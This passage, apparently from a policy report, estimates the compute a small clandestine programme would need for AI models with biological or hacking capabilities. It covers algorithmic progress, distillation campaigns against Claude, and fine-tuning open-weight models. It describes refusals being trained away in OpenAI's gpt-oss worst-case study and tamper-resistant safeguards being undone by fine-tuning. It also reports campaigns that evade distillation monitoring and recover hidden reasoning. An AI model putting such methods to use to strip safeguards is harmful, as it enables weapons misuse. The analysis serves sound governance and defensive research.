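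It also found differences between developers much larger than a year of progress. Some needed 61 times less compute than others to reach the same score. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency made 41 times better use of compute than those at the 10th. Trend lines track the most efficient models, so they show the least compute that anyone has needed. A clandestine team of ordinary skill could easily need ten times as much.

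Training aimed at benchmarks also inflates the estimates. Developers know which tests the public watches, and a model can improve on those faster than on anything else. Anson Ho would lower his estimate only slightly for this, since models carry some of their gains over to new tasks. The reduction should perhaps be larger for hazardous capabilities. Test scores may overstate practical ability, as in the laboratory trial with novices, and a small model that matches Claude Opus 4 on published tests might not match it in a weapons programme.

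*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a rapid fall in compute requirements. It used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores that developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. The relationship was fitted to earlier models and checked against later ones, and on four of six benchmarks the old limits still held. If compute requirements were falling 10x a year for all skills, later models should have regularly exceeded those limits. Mathematical reasoning was the exception, with a limit that kept rising. Progress may therefore be much faster for skills that developers can train on problems with checkable answers. Hacking is such a skill, because a program can check whether an attack worked, but much of biology is not.

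Post-training is the largest gap in the data, and this gap biases the estimates downward. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to fit a trend, but separate studies suggest large gains. According to Anson Ho's review, early reasoning models improved efficiency tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks, and earlier post-training techniques were usually worth 5x to 30x each. His estimate of 10x a year is higher than most pre-training estimates largely because of these gains.

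### Gains that grow with scale

The formula for C(t) also assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

The researchers began with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most of the modern components had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the Transformer from an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), they gave a gain of 7.9x, less than the 21.7x expected from multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for other advances brought the total to only about 76x, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated 22,000x for the same period.

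To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, none larger than 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted a curve of the form

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer pulls further ahead the larger the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

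The curves give the Transformer a 352-fold advantage when extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and training data, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale. An earlier version of the paper put the total above 20,000x and the yearly rate at 2.23x.

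The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest runs in the experiments used around 10^18 FLOP and the curves extend about four orders of magnitude beyond that. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% narrower or wider, with the curves still matching the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be 485x or 35,860x. Over eleven years, that range is 1.8x to 2.6x a year. The yearly rate is therefore much less sensitive to this gap than the total is, provided that the curves keep their shape. The experiments also left out data and post-training, so 2.1x a year estimates only part of software progress.

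*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a training-compute cap would affect algorithmic progress. Using the earlier version's numbers, it compares a world of growing compute with one where every run stays at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency rises 21,400-fold in the first but only 155-fold in the second, and its doubling time lengthens from about 7 months (3.3x a year) to about 13 (1.9x a year). Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer. Without another invention of that kind, progress at a fixed scale would be slower still.

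*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider reading of the literature. Improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

More recent advances may depend on scale as well. Forethought points to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a fixed gain of 2x, but two other studies put it at 7x and 20x in larger runs and found that it kept growing. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, probably works only above a minimum model size, because training has little to reward when the model almost never solves a problem. Forethought believes this but concedes that there is no conclusive evidence.

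### Better data and small models

Better data may help small models more than large ones. In the newest experiment on this, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*) trained models from scratch, pairing the published model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest collection held web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest collection was drawn from the whole web, using a trained program to select the text that most improves a model.

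In training runs of 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data improved efficiency by 12x, and six years of better models improved it by 3.7x. Together they improved it by about 15x, or 1.57x a year, well below the 44x that would result if the two gains multiplied. These figures are based on scores from ten fairly easy tests, so they may miss gains in harder skills.

Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters most at small scale. Poor text uses up a small model's limited capacity. A large model has room for almost any text, but it performs worse when strict filtering leaves too little training data. Forethought cites another study in which filtering helped less as compute increased and eventually hurt performance.

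The cost of matching GPT-2 provides a rough check on the rate Patel and Han measured. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. A modern program called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight H100s, which costs $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits this 600-fold saving into 6x for cheaper hardware, 2.5x for better use of it, 5x for learning algorithms and 8x for data. This split is a guess, but if it is right, algorithms and data together cut the FLOP needed 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7x a year, which is close to Patel and Han's rate.

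Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data has driven most of the gains at large scale too, though he thinks algorithms have been contributing more again since reinforcement learning began to work. Developers' spending on data fits his view. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

Anyone can download a well-filtered public dataset, so a clandestine programme gets years of other people's work for free. But the problems, expert answers and practice environments that companies buy for post-training are mostly private. Filtering also has limits, because it only selects from a fixed stock of text.

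### The rate that applies to a small cluster

The results for "small" runs do not apply directly to a clandestine cluster, because small in the experiments means 10^15 to 10^19 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues credit the Transformer with its 352-fold advantage at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in under ten days. An unmonitored cluster of that size already gets almost all the benefit that scale-dependent methods offered up to 2023. It would miss methods that begin to help only at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Researchers confined to small runs would also struggle to discover such methods, because the benefit barely shows at the sizes they can test.

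The formula becomes less accurate over long periods because some methods save less compute in smaller training runs. As the compute needed for a capability falls from 10^26 FLOP towards 10^23, each further saving has to be made in a smaller run, so a rate of savings measured on large models will overstate the later ones.

Algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs partly because the companies paying for the research were building ever larger clusters. An agreement limiting compute might change this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting limit, developers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Any resulting reduction in the compute needed would be permanent. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett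 (2026) rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a published method.

For a programme that trains from scratch without help from stronger models, the best estimate seems to be about a 3x reduction in the compute needed each year. This matches the historical pre-training figure and the one study that separates developers. It is higher than the 1.6x to 2.1x from controlled experiments, which leave out post-training. For a programme that can use everything the rest of the world releases, including the outputs of stronger models, Anson Ho's estimate of 10x a year is more suitable. The table applies both rates, and the ends of Ho's 80% interval, to the 10^26 FLOP assumed to be needed in mid-2025 for a model that can help with known biological or chemical weapons.

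| Software progress | Compute halves every | Compute needed at the end of 2026 | H100-equivalents to train it in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 12 months | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,100 |
| 3x a year | 7.6 months | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 620 |
| 10x a year | 3.6 months | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 100 |
| 50x a year | 2.1 months | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 |

After eighteen months, the minimum cluster is 125 times larger at the lowest rate than at the highest. The last row is hard to believe for training from scratch, because the controlled experiments found so little improvement. The 10x row is quite plausible, and its minimum cluster is about the size at which Miotti and colleagues would start to require a licence.

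## Copying capabilities from stronger models by distillation

Anson Ho's estimate of a tenfold yearly fall in compute applies to a programme that can learn from models stronger than its own. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The technique also works on a competitor's model if the developer can collect enough of its answers.

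### Why imitation is cheap

The student trains on the teacher's answers much as it would on any other text, by predicting each token in turn. In the strict sense of distillation, it also learns the probability the teacher gave to every other possible token, which carries more information than the finished text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that people now use "distillation" for training on the text alone.

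The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) shows how much less computation it takes to imitate a capability than to discover it. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train its model to reason. The model attempted problems, and a program rewarded it when its final answer was correct. The first version, R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question, about 5.3 million in total, and some were tens of thousands of tokens long. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. From each attempt, the model learned little more than whether it had succeeded, whereas a student model that copies a correct solution gets a correction at every token and spends no computation on failed attempts.

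DeepSeek used about 142,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero and R1 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Generating the worked answers later used to train the student models took 5,000 chip-hours. Sixteen H800s would need about a year for the reinforcement learning and 13 days for the answers.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing open-weight models on this set of roughly 800,000 answers, three-quarters of which were worked solutions to reasoning problems. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on written samples, although Epoch AI describes the result as distillation in the strict sense. Using written samples makes the experiment more relevant to copying a competitor's model, because text is usually all an outside customer can collect.

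The table gives the scores of the four students that Epoch AI compares, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. It also includes DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek used to make R1. MATH is a set of competition problems. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
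| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 39.2% | 90.2% | 59.1% |

The 14-billion-parameter student matches DeepSeek-V3 on science questions and does far better on AIME. Part of the gain comes from writing longer reasoning before answering, which takes more inference compute. R1 stores 671 billion parameters and uses only 37 billion for any one token, so the 32-billion-parameter student needs about a twentieth of R1's memory but almost as much computation per token.

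Smaller students do much worse on hard problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter student still solves most MATH problems, but its GPQA score is not far above what guessing would get.

### The compute for one student

DeepSeek's 804,745 samples average 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes

6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

On the usual assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would finish one pass through the data in about 14 hours. DeepSeek trained on the data two or three times, which raises the total to between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP and the time to between one and two days. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the same training would take three to four and a half days. The highest total is a quarter of 10^22 FLOP, the lowest threshold in any of the four proposals.

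This sum leaves out the compute used to train the base model and run the teacher. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) includes the teacher and estimates that distilling R1 into an 8-billion-parameter student takes 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP, against 1.7 × 10^24 to train an ordinary model of the same size. It concludes that distillation is over 2,000 times more efficient. Two simplifications roughly cancel out. The paper counts all of the teacher's parameters, although the teacher uses about a twentieth of them for each token, and the paper assumes 600 million tokens of data, about a seventh of the number in DeepSeek's table.

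The more serious problem is that the student in their example is the ordinary model with some extra training, so someone had already used 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train it. A programme that had to train the base model itself would need about three and a half years on 16 H100s before it could begin to distil. The 2,000-fold saving therefore applies only if a programme can download a base model, as anyone currently can.

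### Savings on one skill and on many

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on which skills the student needs. Epoch AI used the R1 students to estimate how much more pre-training an undistilled model would need to match them. The saving was several-fold on GPQA but several orders of magnitude on MATH. This gap suggests that the student acquires a few skills with very little compute and the rest of the teacher's abilities with closer to the usual amount.

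The evidence on broad ability is thin. Olmo 3, an open-weight model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most that sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do considerably worse on some tests. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that a student can get very close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

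The previous section estimated that, if software progress is 3x a year, the biology hazard would require 620 H100-equivalents for a year at the end of 2026. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of five, that falls to about 120, close to the 100 implied by Ho's rate of 10x a year. The two adjustments largely describe the same thing, so applying both would count much of the reduction twice.

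Much of what small students lose is knowledge. A solution to a mathematics problem shows most of the steps that the student has to learn, while a fact about a particular protein helps only with questions about that protein, and a small model has less room for facts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall. This weakness probably protects against biological misuse more than against hacking, where a program can supply the model with documentation.

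Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims, by contrast, that in the company's own research a student distilled from a leading model could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the teacher's answers used to train it contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the student's improved general reasoning and adds that the teacher's safeguards do not carry over. The report gives no figures, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation of its models.

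A controlled experiment provides some independent evidence of transfer, at least for larger students. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher model answer the same questions twice, once briefly and once with its full reasoning, and trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one set or the other. When all the questions were mathematical, training on full reasoning instead of brief answers raised the 14-billion-parameter student's score on general multiple-choice questions from 81.5% to 90.3%, but lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter student's score from 45.7% to 30.8%. Large students apparently learned something from mathematics that helped them in other subjects, while the smallest lost some of their earlier ability.

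### Comparisons at equal compute

That experiment mainly tested whether copying a teacher's reasoning is worth the resources it takes. For students of equal size, it usually is. Those trained on full reasoning beat those trained on brief answers in 28 of 40 comparisons. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on full reasoning even outscored a 14-billion-parameter student trained on brief answers.

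However, the reasoning texts were 5 to 20 times as long, so training on them took proportionally more compute. Boizard and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, larger students trained on brief answers generally did as well or better. On general multiple-choice questions, for example, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on brief answers was about as accurate as a 3-billion-parameter reasoning student, using only a fifth of the training compute. Full reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks, and mainly for students with at least 7 billion parameters. Training a student on brief answers first, then on full reasoning for the last 25% to 50% of its examples, gave most of the benefit.

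The researchers trained every student on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would allow to go undeclared. The extra training would take a programme of that size only days, which would hardly deter it. The longer answers matter more once the model is in use, because every task then takes several times as much computation.

### What imitation does not supply

A student trained only on finished answers learns how the teacher behaves in the situations those answers cover. Work such as hacking involves long sequences of actions, and a small mistake can put the student in a situation that no example covered. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, argues that reasoning across many environments typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation can still shorten that training, because a student that already solves some of the problems gets useful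 rewards from the start.

A stronger model can also help directly with reinforcement learning. In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards. The programme would still need realistic practice environments and enough chips to run the attempts. DeepSeek's 142,000 chip-hours are a high estimate of what a small model would need, but they indicate that this part of the work would still take longer than a weekend.

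Distillation brings a student model closer to the best available teacher, but offers no obvious way to surpass it without further training. Distillation may still be enough for a secret programme that aims only to catch up.

### The campaigns to copy Claude

In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaching its terms of service by copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of one request and its answer. In September, Anthropic published larger counts and named more companies.

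| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Abilities targeted | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of tools | no count given |
| Alibaba | not named | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | over 151 million, May to July |

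When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Another company, Zhipu, specifically set out to copy hacking skills. It gave up on Claude Fable, whose safeguards were degrading the results, and switched to less protected models from Anthropic and another American laboratory.

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that many tokens would take 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or two weeks on 16 H100s. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion tokens. Training on them would take seven months on the same chips and exceed the 10^23 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban post-training. Both companies have far more than 16 chips and probably did not train on everything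 they collected.

American agencies attribute much of China's AI progress to distillation. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Epoch AI's figures are consistent with a smaller role. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be odd if their models' capabilities came mostly from copied answers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls for sanctions but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much capability a campaign yields. The exchange counts show that the companies thought the answers worth having, but they are little help in estimating how much the companies' models improved.

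### The dispute over Kimi K3

That uncertainty led to a diplomatic dispute in July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model anyone can download. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a heist of American intellectual property.

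*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports the replies. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Several AI experts called the accusation political or reckless. They said the officials had offered no evidence, that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, and that K3 contained its own technical innovations.

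Xian's argument is good against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, because pre-training a model of that class takes months. It is weaker if Fable's answers were only used to improve K3 near the end, since fine-tuning on distilled data can take days. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 is also dated June 9, which would make the gap five weeks. Anthropic's September account supports the general charge that Moonshot was collecting Claude's answers for training, but Anthropic reported that the great majority of requests in one ten-day sample went to Opus, an older line of models. Moonshot very probably distilled Claude, but the specific claim about Fable 5 remains unproven.

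### Dependence on a teacher

To distil a closed model, a clandestine programme has to use a service run by someone else, and the provider can make that difficult. The simplest defence is to keep the best models away from the public. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use. Restricting access also shuts out legitimate users, so companies are unlikely to do it with most of their products.

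Providers also hide the teacher model's full reasoning. Claude, for example, now shows only a summary, which makes stolen answers less useful for training. Several companies found ways to recover some of the hidden text, and Anthropic has since added further protections.

Monitoring is the third obstacle. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive requests that focus on a few valuable skills, tries to trace them to one organisation, and can demand proof of identity. It shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Just Security regards such defences as triage, because banned customers return within hours and face no serious penalty. The campaigns kept growing after Anthropic exposed them in February. An agreement could add penalties and require every provider to monitor in the same way.

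Even so, monitoring is better suited to catching a large company than a small programme. The R1 students learned from about 800,000 samples, a two-hundredth of the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. In its own experiments, Anthropic achieved significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

None of these defences applies to a teacher that the programme can download. R1 has been downloadable since its release, and anyone who runs it can see its reasoning and token probabilities. DeepSeek can neither count the questions put to those copies nor withdraw them, and a 16-chip cluster could supply the 5,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek used to create its training answers. The programme gains less from distilling a downloadable teacher, because it already has a model at least as capable as the student. The main benefit is a smaller copy that needs fewer chips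 to run. Distillation is most dangerous when a closed teacher has a hazardous capability that no downloadable model yet has, and an open-weight base model is large enough to learn it.

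## Fine-tuning open-weight models

Training is the largest cost of building a model, and a small programme can avoid it by starting from an open-weight one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss-20b. Sixteen H100s would take almost ten years to do that much computation, on the usual assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. Downloading the finished model is free, and the programme also avoids the data collection and failed experiments that came before the final training run.

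| Open-weight model | Released | Estimated training compute | Time on 16 H100s | Epoch AI's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.8 years | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.4 years | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.8 years | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 11.6 years | 148 |

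The score combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4, the model that first triggered Anthropic's stronger safeguards, scores 143. All four open models score above that or within the margin of error, and they were trained with roughly a twentieth of the 10^26 FLOP assumed for the biology hazard. A programme that wants a model of about Opus 4's general ability therefore no longer has to train one, although a general score does not show that the open models would help as much as Opus 4 with a weapon.

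### How far open models trail closed ones

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average. In May 2026, it estimated that the average lag since January had been four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, has no newer overall figure, but its later results for single skills show longer lags. Open models were about seven months behind at visual reasoning in September and six to seven months at hacking in October.

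Government testers have reached similar figures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model on par with GPT-5.2 overall, which was six months older, and with Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, which was four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

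The lag varies a lot by skill. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Mythos Preview at 92.9%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. GPQA has become too easy to separate the best models, so the near-tie is weak evidence that open models have caught up in biology. It does suggest that their knowledge of science is no longer an obvious weakness.

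### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3, the Moonshot model at the centre of July's distillation dispute, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At launch, Moonshot said on its Kimi website that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published the model's weights under a licence that lets people modify them and sets extra conditions mainly for large commercial users.

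The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the best closed models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The leading models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder.

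Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 keeps long attacks on track much better than earlier open models, though it solved none of the problems in the company's hardest set.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and released its weights after two weeks of safety testing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the model is strong at building complete attacks without human help, the ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the test scores. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

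Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in warning about open ones, but others have also found GLM-5.3 formidable. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on a widely used browser for about $1,000 of computing.

Anthropic's comparison probably overstates how close GLM-5.3 is to Mythos Preview across hacking as a whole. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a broader index and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, which, counting back from August, was before Mythos Preview existed. Even so, a capability that took an estimated 10^27 FLOP to reach in early 2026 was at least partly available as a free download by the autumn. A programme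 that downloads a model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs many chips to run it, but not the 32,000 H100s it would take to train one in a year.

### The compute needed for fine-tuning

Changing a published model takes very little computation. In an experiment designed to test a safeguard, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. By the formula for training compute, that is

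6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude more than these fine-tuning runs used. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would do the runs' computation in 13 minutes. The actual runs used their chips much less efficiently and took about 17 hours on two H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. At that efficiency, 16 chips would take about two hours.

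Fine-tuning a larger model such as DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on the same text would take 7 × 10^19 FLOP. Compute caps do not prevent training at this scale. It is much harder to determine whether so little training would give anyone a hazardous model.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Developers usually test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but anyone who has the parameters can usually train the refusals away. OpenAI therefore trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, then trained them further to be as capable as possible at biology or hacking (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

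The attacker in the study has strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. At MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, that budget would pay for ten times the post-training that Scher and colleagues would allow, and 16 H100s would need two years to do that much computation. This attacker is therefore considerably stronger than a programme with 16 chips.

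The researchers tested the models' knowledge of biology mostly with written questions. Some questions tested practical laboratory knowledge or the ability to find the mistake in a procedure, and others covered the stages of creating a biological threat. One test used procedures that scientists with PhDs had used and written down, and that nobody could find online. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran four more tests. The researchers tested hacking with competition puzzles and five simulated networks. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High level, and of open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

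In biology, the further training helped considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. On SecureBio's tests it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 with a web browser. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only slightly to the biological risk.

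Training for hacking raised scores on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any test. Without hints, every model failed on all the simulated networks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. Repeated attempts would help, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on somebody else's network probably could not.

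OpenAI did not give the other open models the same treatment, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison and so strengthens the conclusion that its release added little risk. The absolute level of risk is much less certain. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers acknowledge that more pre-training on hazardous subjects might have achieved more. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the real activity, and written tests predicted novices' laboratory results poorly in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

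Wallace and colleagues also point out a flaw in judging each release by how much danger it adds. Each model in a series could be only slightly more dangerous than the last, yet together they could take open models past the High level. They thought even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

OpenAI's study is now 16 months old, and open models have become much stronger. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 152, compared with 141 for gpt-oss-120b. The government tests of GLM-5.2 give only minimum estimates, because CAISI left the model's built-in refusals in place and AISI made no special effort to draw out its best performance. They therefore do not update OpenAI's study. In biology, CAISI measured only how willingly and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions, not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered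 more of them than American models did but fewer than other Chinese models.

### Filtering the training data

A developer could leave hazardous knowledge out of a model's training data so that no one can extract it from the model later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in biology. A simple program searched every document for words associated with biological threats, and a small language model then reviewed the flagged documents. This filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The researchers trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text and tested them with questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

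The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on these questions and about as well on everything else. They still did poorly on questions about biological threats after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about the subject (each step adjusts the model once).

Other safeguards have held up much less well. O'Brien and colleagues found that people could consistently undo earlier tamper-resistant methods within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these methods, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but its effect wore off quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text. Another method, from Tamirisa and colleagues, damaged unrelated abilities and still resisted fine-tuning poorly. Training models on deliberately false biology added no clear protection.

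Filtering has limits too. A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone includes in the prompt, though O'Brien and colleagues observe that the model adds less in this case, since a person who can find the information could also read it without help. No combination of defences in the study withstood every attack. The study tested factual knowledge in small models that were well behind the best of their size, so nobody knows whether a filtered model with trillions of parameters would work out some of the missing knowledge by reasoning.

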